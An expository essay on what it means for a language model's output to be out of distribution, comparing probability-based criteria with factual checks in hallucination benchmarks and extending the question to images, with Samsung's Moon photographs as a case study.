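# What makes a language model's output out of distribution: factual checks, statistical criteria and where to draw the boundary

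## What it could mean for an output to be out of distribution

A large language model writes by drawing one small unit, called a token, after another, each time from a list of probabilities that it computes from the text so far. It learns to compute those probabilities from an enormous collection of documents. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of words, parts of words and, in models that handle pictures and sound, coded patches of an image or a recording. When a model produces something false or bizarre, people say that it hallucinated, and a popular explanation is that the output lay outside the distribution of the training data. A distribution is an assignment of probabilities to possible outcomes. The explanation is exact only once somebody specifies which distribution is meant and how far from it an output must be to count as outside.

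In *Specifying hallucinations* (2023), a post for his newsletter Interconnects, machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert described a model as hallucinating when it picks its next token from a set "really far away from the training distribution". He then asked what constitutes an out-of-distribution sample and how to draw the bounds. He observed that for language, people often decide by checking the facts. If a model says Barack Obama was inaugurated in 2008, they will call it a hallucination, because Obama took office in January 2009. Andrej Karpathy, another researcher, described the same habit in a remark that Willison (2023) reposted. He said that everything these models produce is dream-like text, and that people call it a "hallucination" only when it is factually incorrect.

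But the Obama answer is an odd example of an output far from the training data. Obama won his first presidential election in November 2008, so his name and that year must appear together in a vast number of documents. A fact-check tests whether an answer is true of the world, but whether the answer is out of distribution depends on its probability. Lambert also doubted that the fact-check carries over to images, where a camera or an eye has already processed the scene, or to robotics, where a token may represent a slice of voltage. When a reader of Interconnects suggested using token probabilities to decide what is out of distribution, he replied that the taxonomy of hallucinations still needed expanding.

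### From scores to sampled text

At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out the usual form. The network condenses the text so far into a vector h of d numbers and multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for each of the v tokens, so that Wh is a list of v logits, z₁ to z_v. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. With the temperature T included, it reads:

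p̂(token i | text so far) = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_v / T)]

Here p̂ stands for the model's distribution, and p will stand for the distribution of the data. Whoever runs the model sets T, and T = 1 leaves the probabilities as the network learned them. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens that might follow "Obama was inaugurated in", with logits of 5 for "2009", 3 for "2008" and −5 for "banana":

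| Temperature | "2009" | "2008" | "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | about 1 in 25,000 |
| 2 | 72.7% | 26.8% | about 1 in 200 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) list temperature among several ways of moving probability from the tail of the distribution to its head. Other sampling methods discard the tail altogether.

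Sampling means drawing one token at random with these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. At T = 1 the toy model answers "2008" about one time in eight, although it gives "2009" the highest probability. Lambert meant roughly this when he wrote that a model probably has the information it needs about Obama and will still sometimes sample a wrong answer.

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

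p̂(w₁ … w_m) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(w_m | w₁ … w_{m−1})

Researchers mostly work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

### Support and effective support

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. Support is useless as a boundary for the model's own distribution, p̂, because it excludes almost nothing. Unless somebody has blocked certain tokens, it contains every finite string that the vocabulary can spell, including "banana" repeated twenty times. This is because the exponential of any finite number is positive, so softmax never returns a zero, and a string's probability is a product of these positive numbers. Kalai and Vempala (2023) conclude in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which gives every string positive probability will hallucinate (generate false information) with positive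 probability.

A model can only sample outputs to which it assigns a probability above zero, so any boundary that excludes some of its samples has to be set higher than zero. The effective support is the set of outputs whose probability is at least some small chosen number ε. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this idea to study reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. The paper points out that many correct solutions are so improbable that they won't appear in a realistic number of samples. It therefore adds up the probabilities of all the correct solutions to a question and counts the question as accessible when the sum exceeds ε.

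In practice, researchers have to estimate a model's effective support by sampling. If a model solves a question with probability s on each try, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For s = 1 in 10,000, that is about 10% with 1,024 tries and about 56% with 8,192. So the same model will usually seem unable to solve the question with the smaller number of tries, but more often than not able to with the larger. The threshold ε is therefore a choice. It is also still a threshold on the model's own distribution p̂, so an output can be well inside the effective support because the model has learned something wrong.

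### Four things to measure against

If the model's own support cannot determine which outputs are out of distribution, the term needs another reference, and people seem to use at least four.

In one sense, an output is out of distribution if it doesn't appear in the training corpus. In principle, one can check this definitively by searching the finite corpus for the string. But by this criterion most good prose is out of distribution, because nearly every reasonably long sentence is absent from the corpus. As Lambert says, language has so many combinations that a model will always be entering new terrain.

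People usually use "the distribution" to mean the population p from which somebody could have collected the corpus. *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical study of hallucination, distinguishes three objects: a true distribution of documents, which it treats as one draw from a wider family of possible distributions; a training sample of n documents from the true distribution; and the predictive distribution that a learning algorithm produces from the sample. A sentence that isn't in the corpus can still be likely under p. Statisticians call the total probability of everything missing from the sample the "missing mass". A good model has to assign some probability to what the sample missed, because otherwise it could only repeat what the sample contained.

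Nobody can observe p directly, and Finlayson and colleagues concede in a footnote that for natural language it is not entirely clear what the "true" distribution means. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) includes experiments on a small artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before it, so the experimenters knew exactly which continuations were possible. For English, they used held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, as a stand-in. If the held-out pages contain "the end of", for example, then "end" counts as a candidate for the gap between "the" and "of". A word's appearance in that gap is decent evidence that it belongs there, but its absence is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

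Theorists sometimes idealise p as well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides all plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and assumes for its proofs that p gives the errors zero probability. It does this to show that a model would make mistakes even after training on flawless data, and it acknowledges that real corpora contain errors and half-truths. False and out of distribution therefore coincide under the idealised p, but not under the p of actual web text.

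The model's own distribution p̂ can also serve as a reference if we measure how improbable an output was rather than whether it was possible. Whoever runs the model can compute this, which is a great advantage. But p̂ is the model's estimate of p and includes all the model's mistakes, so a confident error will look normal.

Finally, an output could fall outside the domain that the deployer intends, which is the sense Lambert spends most of his post on. People pay for entertainment chatbots largely for opinions and personalities from outside the training distribution, but the same rate of surprise does far more damage in medical advice. He suspects that unexpected actions in narrow robotic control are close to useful exploration, whereas nobody wants a model with a mouse and keyboard to press random keys.

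Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, describe this mismatch as one between the source, which is the distribution that produced the data, and the target, which is the distribution somebody cares about. One of their examples is that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention the colour of a yellow one. That description fits the source but is wrong for a deployer who wants to know what bananas look like.

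### How post-training moves the model away from its data

So far we have treated p̂ as an attempt to copy p, which is accurate for pretraining, the first stage of training. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over training examples x, and of all possible distributions, p̂ = p gives the lowest value. Wagner and Abend call this distribution estimation. They contrast it with response prediction, which means returning the one best answer, and argue that the two have different ideal outputs even for the same question.

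Wagner and Abend give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that has estimated the distribution of tosses and samples from it will output "heads" 60% of the time, and its output will match the toss in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. A model that is meant to predict each toss should output "heads" every time, and will be right in 60% of cases. What people write about coins has a different distribution again, in which Wagner and Abend report a bias towards "heads" on top of the coin's own. The difference between sampling and predicting also appears in grammar. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a pretrained model should give "are" roughly the probability with which writers use it there. If a user asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is the most frequent continuation, the model should answer "are" with probability close to 1.

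Post-training pushes a model from estimation towards prediction. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of instructions with helpful responses, and since people assembled those responses for their helpfulness, they follow a different distribution from web text. Then comes training on rewards. A reward attaches to a single output and not to a distribution, so the way to collect the most of it is to put all the probability on the best-scoring response. What usually prevents this is a penalty for leaving the starting model. In the form that Wu and colleagues give, training maximises the average of

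R − (1/β) log(p̂_new / p̂_old)

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets how weak the penalty is. The maximum has a simple shape: multiply the old probability of every correct answer by exp(β), leave the wrong answers alone, and rescale so that everything adds up to 1. Take exp(β) = 100. A question that the old model got right half the time now comes out right 99% of the time, and one that it solved once in 10,000 tries comes out right about once in 101. No probability has gone from zero to positive or back, so the support in the strict sense is exactly what it was. The effective support has changed a great deal.

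Under the formula, training cannot make any question harder. Wu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, with its starting point on 3,404 questions, allowing each model a thousand or more tries per question. Both models solved 2,388 of them. The trained model solved 48 that the starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Those losses must come either from differences between actual training and the formula or from luck in the sampling. The trained models were still much better on a single try, which is what most users see.

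There is also evidence that reinforcement learning changes what the probabilities mean. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and that they no longer matched well after reinforcement learning. Many researchers treat this as a fault to repair, which Wagner and Abend call a category error. They argue that once the task is prediction, the probability of generating an answer is not supposed to equal the probability that the answer is correct. Their position paper describes an ideal model and does not measure how far any real chat model has moved between the two tasks, though with the penalty in place it has presumably moved only part of the way. This makes it harder to draw a boundary using a chat model's probabilities, because an answer may have a low probability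 either because writers seldom say such a thing or because the reward disfavoured it, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

### Tokens, sequences and claims

Whether an output is out of distribution can also depend on whether we judge a single token, the whole sequence, or a claim that the sequence makes.

Claims are the hardest to pin down, because many strings can report the same event. "Heads" and "the coin landed on heads" compete for probability although they mean the same. If fifty phrasings of an answer have a probability of 1% each, every one of them looks rare and the claim itself has a probability of 50%. The remedy that Wagner and Abend describe is to map each string to the event it refers to and add up:

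p̂(claim) = sum of p̂(string) over all strings that express the claim

They are sceptical that this generalises. It is unclear where "probably heads" should go, and a realistic answer contains many claims at once.

Conversely, a string can be defective without claiming anything false. Kalai and colleagues include "Greatings. How kan eye help?" among their examples of errors, though it contains no claim a fact-checker could refute. Their theory classifies whole strings as valid or not, whereas Lambert described the choice of the next token.

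### Unusual prompts and unusual outputs

"Out of distribution" has an older use in machine learning, for inputs that differ from the training data. Kalai and colleagues list such inputs as one of several causes of error. Their example is the question of which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead, which may be rare in the training data and which some models may answer wrongly. The prompt is unusual, but the wrong answer, "lead", is a common word used where a reader would expect it. A routine prompt can also produce nonsense when the model samples at a high temperature.

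A surprising failure on an odd-looking prompt may have a cause other than the prompt being out of distribution. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The unfamiliar question could be part of the reason, but they put more weight on the model being poorly suited to the task, since it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, counts the letters reliably.

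A response should be judged by its probability given the prompt, which is p(prompt and response) divided by p(prompt). This is undefined if p(prompt) is zero. The data distribution p therefore can't determine which replies are normal for a request that nobody would ever have written, and the judgment has to rest on the model's own probabilities or on what the deployer wants.

### Six outputs to test the criteria on

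The criteria that researchers have proposed disagree most visibly on particular cases, and these six pull them in different directions.

1. "Obama was inaugurated in 2008." This is false, though only by a matter of weeks, and it consists of words that writers constantly put together.

2. An invented birthday for an obscure person, in the right format. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday as day and month, and only if it knew. Three attempts gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01"; his birthday is in autumn. Any date in the calendar would have looked equally normal.

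3. A popular misconception stated as fact, such as "People use only ten per cent of their brains." It is false and common. A model that copied real web text perfectly would repeat it at the rate at which people write it.

4. A correct theorem that nobody had written before. It is true, and it is absent from the corpus by definition. Whether p gives it any appreciable probability depends on whether p describes what mathematicians have written or what they might write.

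5. A string of gibberish, say "vosk 7 the the elmu quarp". It makes no claim, so there is nothing to check, and softmax gives it a positive probability like everything else.

6. An image of a hand with six fingers. Some people do have six fingers on a hand, and photographs of such hands exist, so the picture is not impossible. If the user asked for an ordinary hand, most viewers would call it a mistake all the same, without comparing it with any particular hand in the world.

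## Factual correctness as the test

Of the six outputs, the Obama answer looks the easiest to judge, because anybody can look up the date. But when researchers first said that language systems hallucinate, they meant that the systems produced translations unrelated to the original text, even though such a translation could be true.

### From stray translations to false statements

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". If a system translates a German sentence about the weather as "Paris is the capital of France", the output is true but still a hallucination in this sense. Detecting it requires comparing the translation with the source, not checking an encyclopedia. Later papers distinguished several types. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural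 Machine Translation* (2021) distinguishes hallucinations under perturbation, where altering the source sentence drastically changes the translation, from natural ones, which occur when the source is unaltered. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) separates translations that bear little or no relation to the source from those that wrongly repeat words and phrases.

Research on summarisation widened the meaning of "hallucination". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces this change to Maynez and colleagues (2020), who held that a summary contains a hallucination if the document doesn't support some part of it, even if that part is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which conflict with the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something that the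 source doesn't contain. If a news article says that Obama took office on 20 January 2009, a summary that puts the event in 2008 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that says he took office on a Tuesday contains an extrinsic one, even though 20 January 2009 was a Tuesday.

Chatbots came later, and they often answer questions with no document to compare against. Researchers expanded "the source" to include encyclopedias and general knowledge, and many papers now use "hallucination" for any fluent but false statement. Under that definition, the remark about Tuesday is no longer a hallucination.

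Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, think this last step was a mistake. They reserve "factuality" for correctness against the world, and call an output a hallucination only when it is inconsistent with something the model had access to, either the prompt (an intrinsic hallucination) or the training data (an extrinsic one). By this standard, a model that says people use only ten per cent of their brains has made a factual error but has not hallucinated, since plenty of writers say the same. They separate the two because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline questions when it is uncertain reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, whereas giving it documents to consult improves factuality.

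This definition comes close to the popular explanation that hallucinations lie outside the training distribution, because it uses the training data as its reference. But the definition depends on what the training documents state, not on how probable an output is. An invented birthday is a hallucination even if the date looks ordinary. Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. In practice, their test for extrinsic hallucination is much like checking facts against an encyclopedia.

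### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose somebody asks a model about Barack Obama, and it writes: "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and studied law at Harvard. He was inaugurated in 2008. He ate two boiled eggs on the morning of the ceremony."

One common procedure follows a method called FActScore, which *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) summarises as splitting a text into atomic claims and verifying each against a knowledge source. An atomic claim is one small enough to be true or false by itself. The first sentence contains two of them. The second needs a small repair before anybody can look it up, because "he" has to become "Barack Obama". The checker then finds a relevant passage for each claim, here in an encyclopedia article, and assigns a label:

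| Claim | What the article says | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in Hawaii | He was born in Honolulu | True |
| Obama studied law at Harvard | He has a Harvard law degree | True |
| Obama was inaugurated in 2008 | He took office on 20 January 2009 | False |
| Obama ate two boiled eggs that morning | Nothing about breakfast | Unknown |

The last step is to compute a score, which depends on the scoring rule we apply to these four labels. Two of the four claims have support, so precision is 50%, or 67% if we leave out the unknown claim. If we had judged whole sentences, only one in three would have passed. If a single false claim is enough to fail an answer, the whole answer fails.

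Precision also rewards brevity, since a model could score 100% by writing that Obama was born in Hawaii and stopping there. For long answers, Bang and colleagues therefore combine precision with recall, which they define as the number of supported claims out of a target of 32. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Obama answer has a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/32, so it scores about 11%. The paper also counts unverifiable claims as hallucinations, on the grounds that Wikipedia contains the answer to every prompt it uses. The claim about boiled eggs therefore lowers the score as much as the wrong year does.

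### How well the checks work

HalluLens introduces three tests of extrinsic hallucination. The first uses 5,000 short questions that a language model writes from Wikipedia pages, with new questions for each evaluation so that they can't leak into training data. The second uses 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph. The third asks about nearly 10,000 things that don't exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, and the tested model fails whenever it treats one as real.

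Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024, which newer models have since overtaken. On the short questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.6% correctly and 43.3% incorrectly, and declined to answer 4.1%. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model answered only 31.6% correctly, but it got just 11.6% wrong because it declined more than half the questions. In the test of non-existent things, GPT-4o accepted 42% of them as real and the Llama model accepted 7%. Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which a count of false claims doesn't measure.

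Other language models graded the answers. On short answers, the grader's verdicts on hallucination were 95.6% accurate, and on prompts about non-existent things it agreed with people in 94.8% of cases. For long answers, the figure drops to 76.8%, based on a sample of 500 hand-labelled claims. Some of the errors come from the search for evidence. HalluLens picks out the names in a prompt, looks for Wikipedia pages with those names in their titles, cuts the pages into passages, and gives the grader the five that best match the claim. This search missed the relevant evidence 15.4% of the time. In 6.8% of cases, the search failed but the verdict was still right, as with the claim that human hair is made of keratin. Bang and colleagues suspect that the grader had already learned this fact. If so, the fact-check partly relies on another model's memory rather than on Wikipedia.

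Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested more recent graders and found a different problem, which is that graders and the people who use them may have different criteria in mind. Question-answering benchmarks usually supply a short reference answer, R. One can then flag an answer as a hallucination in either of two ways:

- unsupported: the answer contains at least one claim that R does not support
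- factually wrong: the answer contains at least one claim that R contradicts, or at least one specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is false

Checking whether the reference supports an answer and checking whether the answer is wrong give different results when a correct answer adds something true. If the question is when Obama first took office and the reference is "2009", then "2009, on a Tuesday in January" is unsupported but not wrong.

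Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers for factual correctness, drawn from three small models answering the same 300 questions. A second person labelled 300 of the answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people reached 0.81. When prompted to judge by support in the reference, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.02 against the human labels on the 300 answers from the model Mistral-7B. It flagged 297 of them, including 144 of the 147 that the person considered correct. A prompt to judge factual correctness, with an explanation that absence from the reference is not contradiction, raised its kappa to 0.62. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, going from 0.69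 to 0.71, so two leading models can apply the same loose instruction very differently.

The added detail seems to be much of the reason correct answers are flagged. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the elaborations from answers and graded them by support again, the share of correct answers that were flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. All the answers were in English and came from small models, so the exact figures may not hold for longer answers from today's best systems.

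### A definition that includes the reference

Liu and colleagues think that these disagreements over the word come from leaving the reference unstated. Their definition has four parts:

- a reference world model W, which specifies the possible states of affairs, the possible histories of interaction and the rules about which combinations are allowed. It may be a document, a database or the position on a chessboard
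- a view function V(W, x), which picks out the part of W that is relevant to the prompt x and visible to the model
- a conflict policy P, which determines which source wins when two disagree
- a truth function T, which labels each claim c as true, false or unknown, given W, P and x

If C(y) is the set of claims in an output y, then y hallucinates exactly when

T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

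Their opening example shows what the choice of W can do. A prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. For somebody who studies summarisation, the reference is the passage, and the reply contradicts it. For somebody who studies general question answering, the reference is the actual world, in which the reply is correct. We can add the obvious alternative reply and get the opposite pattern:

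| Reply | Reference: the passage | Reference: the actual world |
|---|---|---|
| "He is fictional and has no real address" | False, so a hallucination | True |
| "He lives at 221B Baker Street" | True | False, so a hallucination |

A reply's probability given this prompt is the same in both columns, so no cut-off on probability can reproduce both.

Liu and colleagues' definition fits the older ones less neatly than they suggest. Maynez and colleagues would count the remark about Tuesday as a hallucination because the article doesn't mention the day. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the natural label for the remark is "unknown", and only "false" makes an output a hallucination. In an example about a company's earnings, they treat the source article as a complete description of events. With that rule, one could call anything the article omits false, and the remark would count as a hallucination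 again. But this would mean labeling the remark false even though the day was a Tuesday.

They also want to restrict "hallucination" to mistaken beliefs about the world, not cases where a model knows it is uncertain but training has taught it to sound confident. The formula can't make that distinction, because it depends only on what the model wrote. Whenever the toy model in the previous section samples "2008", the formula counts its answer as a hallucination, though it would be strange to say the model believed the answer was 2008.

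### Outputs that make no claims

The gibberish string contains no claims, so C(y) is empty. Since C(y) has no false claims, the string passes. Images and sound pose a similar problem, because someone has to decide what claims an image or recording contains before checking them.

Fiction makes statements without asserting them. If a user asks for a new Sherlock Holmes story and the model moves him to Leeds, the sentence "Holmes lived in Leeds" is false of both the world and the original stories, but it misleads nobody. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to detect eleven types of hallucination, excludes creative fiction from its category for fabricated facts. It requires long answers to questions to be factually accurate, and stories to be coherent and logically consistent. One can check a story's coherence and consistency against its earlier text. For example, a character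 who dies in chapter two shouldn't reappear in chapter five unless the story allows for it.

Their eleven types also include output in the wrong format and repetitive text. A fact-check won't find these defects, and a word that covers them all means little more than "bad output".

Opinions are also hard to check for factual correctness. No reference can show that *The Godfather* isn't the best film ever made. But "*The Godfather* was the best film of 1975" contains a mistake, because the film came out in 1972, and whoever extracts the claims has to separate the date from the praise. Valjakka and colleagues' criterion allows for this by testing specific claims such as dates, names and numbers. HalluLens avoids the problem by instructing its question-writer to produce only objective questions. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but we can learn little from its results about the opinionated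 entertainment chatbots that Lambert describes.

### References that are missing, wrong or out of date

Most people's birthdays aren't in any encyclopedia. A checker that can consult only Wikipedia would have to label DeepSeek-V3's guesses about Adam Kalai's birthday "unknown", while Kalai could refute them immediately. The same checker would label the new theorem "unknown", and the long-answer test in HalluLens would count that as a hallucination. A program that verifies formal proofs could label the theorem true. Wikipedia could not settle 5% of the claims that Bang and colleagues checked by hand.

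Even when a reference answer exists, it may be wrong or open to dispute. Bang and colleagues examined TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions designed to tempt models into repeating misconceptions. They tested a Llama model with a common scoring method and concluded that more than 200 answers scored as wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. They attribute some of these cases to the scoring method and the rest to the reference answers. For example, according to one reference answer, there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development, but they cite research that disputes this. In their scheme, a controversial statement isn't a hallucination if something in the training data supports it, so answers on either side of such a dispute could pass.

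People's labels can be wrong as well. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) compares the verdicts of a GPT model and a Gemini model with the human labels in two summarisation datasets. When the two models agreed with each other but disagreed with the label, human adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time in one dataset and 87% in the other. Those rates apply only to these disagreements, so they don't mean most labels are wrong.

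Facts also change. One reference answer in TruthfulQA is that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. Thailand decriminalised cannabis after the benchmark came out and has since reversed course, so that answer was incorrect for a while.

The two definitions disagree about events after the end of a model's training data. A model whose data stop in 2023 will give Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, which has been wrong since the 2024 Games in Paris. Bang and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. Liu and colleagues would, if the reference is the world as it is now, because their formula doesn't depend on whether the correct answer was available to the model. In one of their examples, a model with no documents to consult names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and this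 counts as a hallucination simply because Jon Fosse won.

### Hedged answers

If a model outputs "I think Obama took office in 2008, but I'm not certain," a checker that extracts only the claim about the date will mark it false. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, told its annotators to label an incorrect answer that expresses uncertainty as an error, not a hallucination. *CrossHallu* (2026) gives its automatic judge a similar instruction, and the judge agreed with human labels on 91.1% of 180 answers.

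*HalluScore* (2026) also doesn't count cautious answers as hallucinations, but it does count any answer that includes a phrase such as "many people believe". Presumably this is to stop a model from repeating a misconception by attributing it to others. But the rule also fails our third test output, "Many people believe that we use only ten per cent of our brains", even though it is true.

Annotators can apply such rules consistently. In *Halluscoring 2026*, kappa between the two annotators was at least 0.94 for each of 17 models. This shows that the rules are clear, but annotators could agree just as closely on the opposite rules. Automatic scorers may still miss a hedge because of its wording. The scorer in *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025) did not classify "the provided excerpt does not contain" as a refusal to answer.

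Liu and colleagues say that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are separate claims. Their definition excludes the second unless it is put in a falsifiable form, such as "X is 70% likely to be true". But a single statement of that form can't be falsified either. If a model gives a 70% chance that Obama took office in 2008, the correct date, 2009, doesn't contradict it, because claims with a 70% chance of being true are false 30% of the time. We can collect a hundred such statements and check whether about 70 of them are true, but this measures the calibration of the whole collection and doesn't determine whether the answer about Obama counts as an error.

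### How much naming the reference settles

Liu and colleagues answer most of these cases well by arguing that they are reasons to state the reference, not reasons to stop checking facts. Every benchmark already has a source of truth, a date for it and a rule for conflicts, and people dispute the labels because those choices are hidden. If the Holmes passage is named as the reference, nobody needs to argue about whether the reply was a hallucination. Liu and colleagues recommend versioned sources, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, which would also resolve the Thailand case.

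The experiments of Valjakka and colleagues support this. When they varied the criterion and the structure of a grader's prompt separately, changing the criterion improved agreement with people, but changing the structure made no detectable difference. Stating the right criterion removed most of GPT-5.4's disagreement with the human labels. With that criterion, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached a kappa of between 0.62 and 0.78, depending on whose answers they were grading, compared with 0.81 between the two people.

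Requiring a factual check to name its reference doesn't determine which reference it should use. Someone who asks where Sherlock Holmes lives almost certainly wants to hear about Baker Street, and we know this from what people usually want when they ask such questions, not from any fact about Holmes. The choice of reference therefore depends on the deployer's purpose, as does the meaning of "out of distribution". Claim extraction also still requires judgment, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

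In a game such as chess, the rules and the position determine which moves are legal, so a program can check every claim about them. For open questions, Liu and colleagues accept that checking against a bounded reference tests consistency with the chosen source rather than absolute truth. If that source is a snapshot of Wikipedia, the test will pass a model that repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes and fail one that corrects it.

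## Factual checks on images, sound and actions

If pictures are harder to fact-check than sentences, the reason probably isn't that a device made them. In Interconnects, Lambert asked whether there is a factual truth about an image at all, given that a camera or an eye has processed everything in it. But people process sentences too. The date of Obama's first inauguration reached the encyclopedia through cameras, reporters and editors, and we still call 2009 right and 2008 wrong.

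### Whether a picture can be true or false

In *Truth and Truthfulness in Painting*, the philosopher John Hyman (2021) defines truth as agreement with reality and doesn't restrict it to language. He disagrees with the art historian Ernst Gombrich, who thought that calling a picture true made as little sense as calling a statement green. On Hyman's view, a painting is true in a given respect if its subject is as the painting shows it, and false in that respect otherwise. By this standard he judges Goya's portrait of the Duke of Wellington more truthful than Thomas Lawrence's. He wants a theory of truth to cover maps and photographs as well.

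Hyman also answers an argument close to Lambert's. Another art historian, Meyer Schapiro, wrote that values, methods and viewpoints shape every image an artist makes. Hyman agrees and says the same is true of photographers. But he points out that this counts against truth in pictures only if such influences make truthful communication impossible. He thinks they make it possible, because nobody could learn to tell truth from falsehood without methods and concepts. Newton and Darwin were influenced by their times too. This seems right as a reply to general doubt about truth in pictures, but it gives us no reason to trust any particular camera.

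To apply Hyman's test, we have to know what the picture represents. The same image of a six-fingered hand is accurate as a portrait of a man who has six fingers on that hand, but wrong as a portrait of his five-fingered neighbour. If it portrays no one in particular, the strongest claim we can draw from it is that such a hand exists somewhere, which is true.

Philosophers disagree about to what extent a picture by itself can be true or false. Grzankowski (2015) argues in *Pictures have propositional content* that pictures have content that can be true or false. Even if he is right, a fact-checker needs to know whether anyone is asserting that content, as with a sentence in a novel. Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023) observe in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion* that people can use an accurate, unedited picture to make a false assertion. For example, someone selling a dented car could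 post a genuine photograph from before the accident.

We can check an image for accuracy only if a caption, prompt or purpose establishes what it depicts and which of its features should match the subject. For example, nobody thinks a black-and-white portrait misrepresents the colour of the sitter's skin.

### Samsung's Moon photographs

In 2020, Samsung introduced a phone with Space Zoom, a feature that magnifies up to 100 times, and it has since advertised its phones' pictures of the Moon. In March 2023, a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested where the detail in those pictures came from. MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023) reports that the user shrank a sharp image of the Moon to 170 by 170 pixels, clipped the highlights, blurred the result, displayed it on a monitor and photographed the monitor from a distance with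 a Samsung phone. The phone's picture had considerably more detail than the image on the screen.

Samsung (2023) described the process two days after that report. The phone recognises the Moon, merges more than ten frames into one less noisy picture, and then applies a deep-learning "detail enhancement engine", which users can switch off. The company told PetaPixel, in *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023), that the phone does not overlay any image on the photograph. Merging frames can recover detail that a single frame lacks, but it could hardly have done so here, because the image on the monitor was itself blurred. The extra detail presumably came from what the software had learned about the Moon.

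Whether that detail is false depends on what we compare it with. The photograph is wrong as a picture of the blurred disc on the monitor, which had no visible craters, but it may be accurate as a picture of the Moon. The Moon always keeps nearly the same face towards the Earth, so software that has learned that face can add a crater the lens didn't resolve and put it in the correct place. Such a crater is correct but not supported by the source, like the detail that a summary in the previous section added about Obama taking office on a Tuesday.

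The difference matters to anyone using the photograph as evidence. Suppose an asteroid made a new crater last night. If the phone fills in the surface from what it learned earlier, the photograph could look much the same with or without the crater, so an astronomer could learn little about the crater from it. This is not a defect for someone who wants a souvenir of a moonlit evening. Samsung ends its account by promising to reduce confusion between photographing the real Moon and photographing a picture of it, which suggests that the company takes the real Moon to be the intended reference.

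Filling in detail is riskier for subjects that vary more than the Moon. PetaPixel also reported a zoomed photograph in which what looked like Korean or Chinese characters appeared in place of a distant building's windows. Nobody established which camera settings produced the image. If the phone's software added the characters, we can call them a mistake without any theory of pictures, because the building had windows there.

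In early 2024, Samsung's head of customer experience, Patrick Chomet, looked back on the dispute in an interview for TechRadar, which took its headline from his remark, "There is no such thing as a real picture". He argued that any sensor only reproduces what is in front of it, and that a phone may already have used AI to set the zoom and the focus. Chomet was asserting what Lambert had raised as a doubt. But he also distinguished customers who want to capture a moment as accurately and completely as possible from those who want to make something new. In the second case, Samsung adds a watermark and changes the file's metadata.

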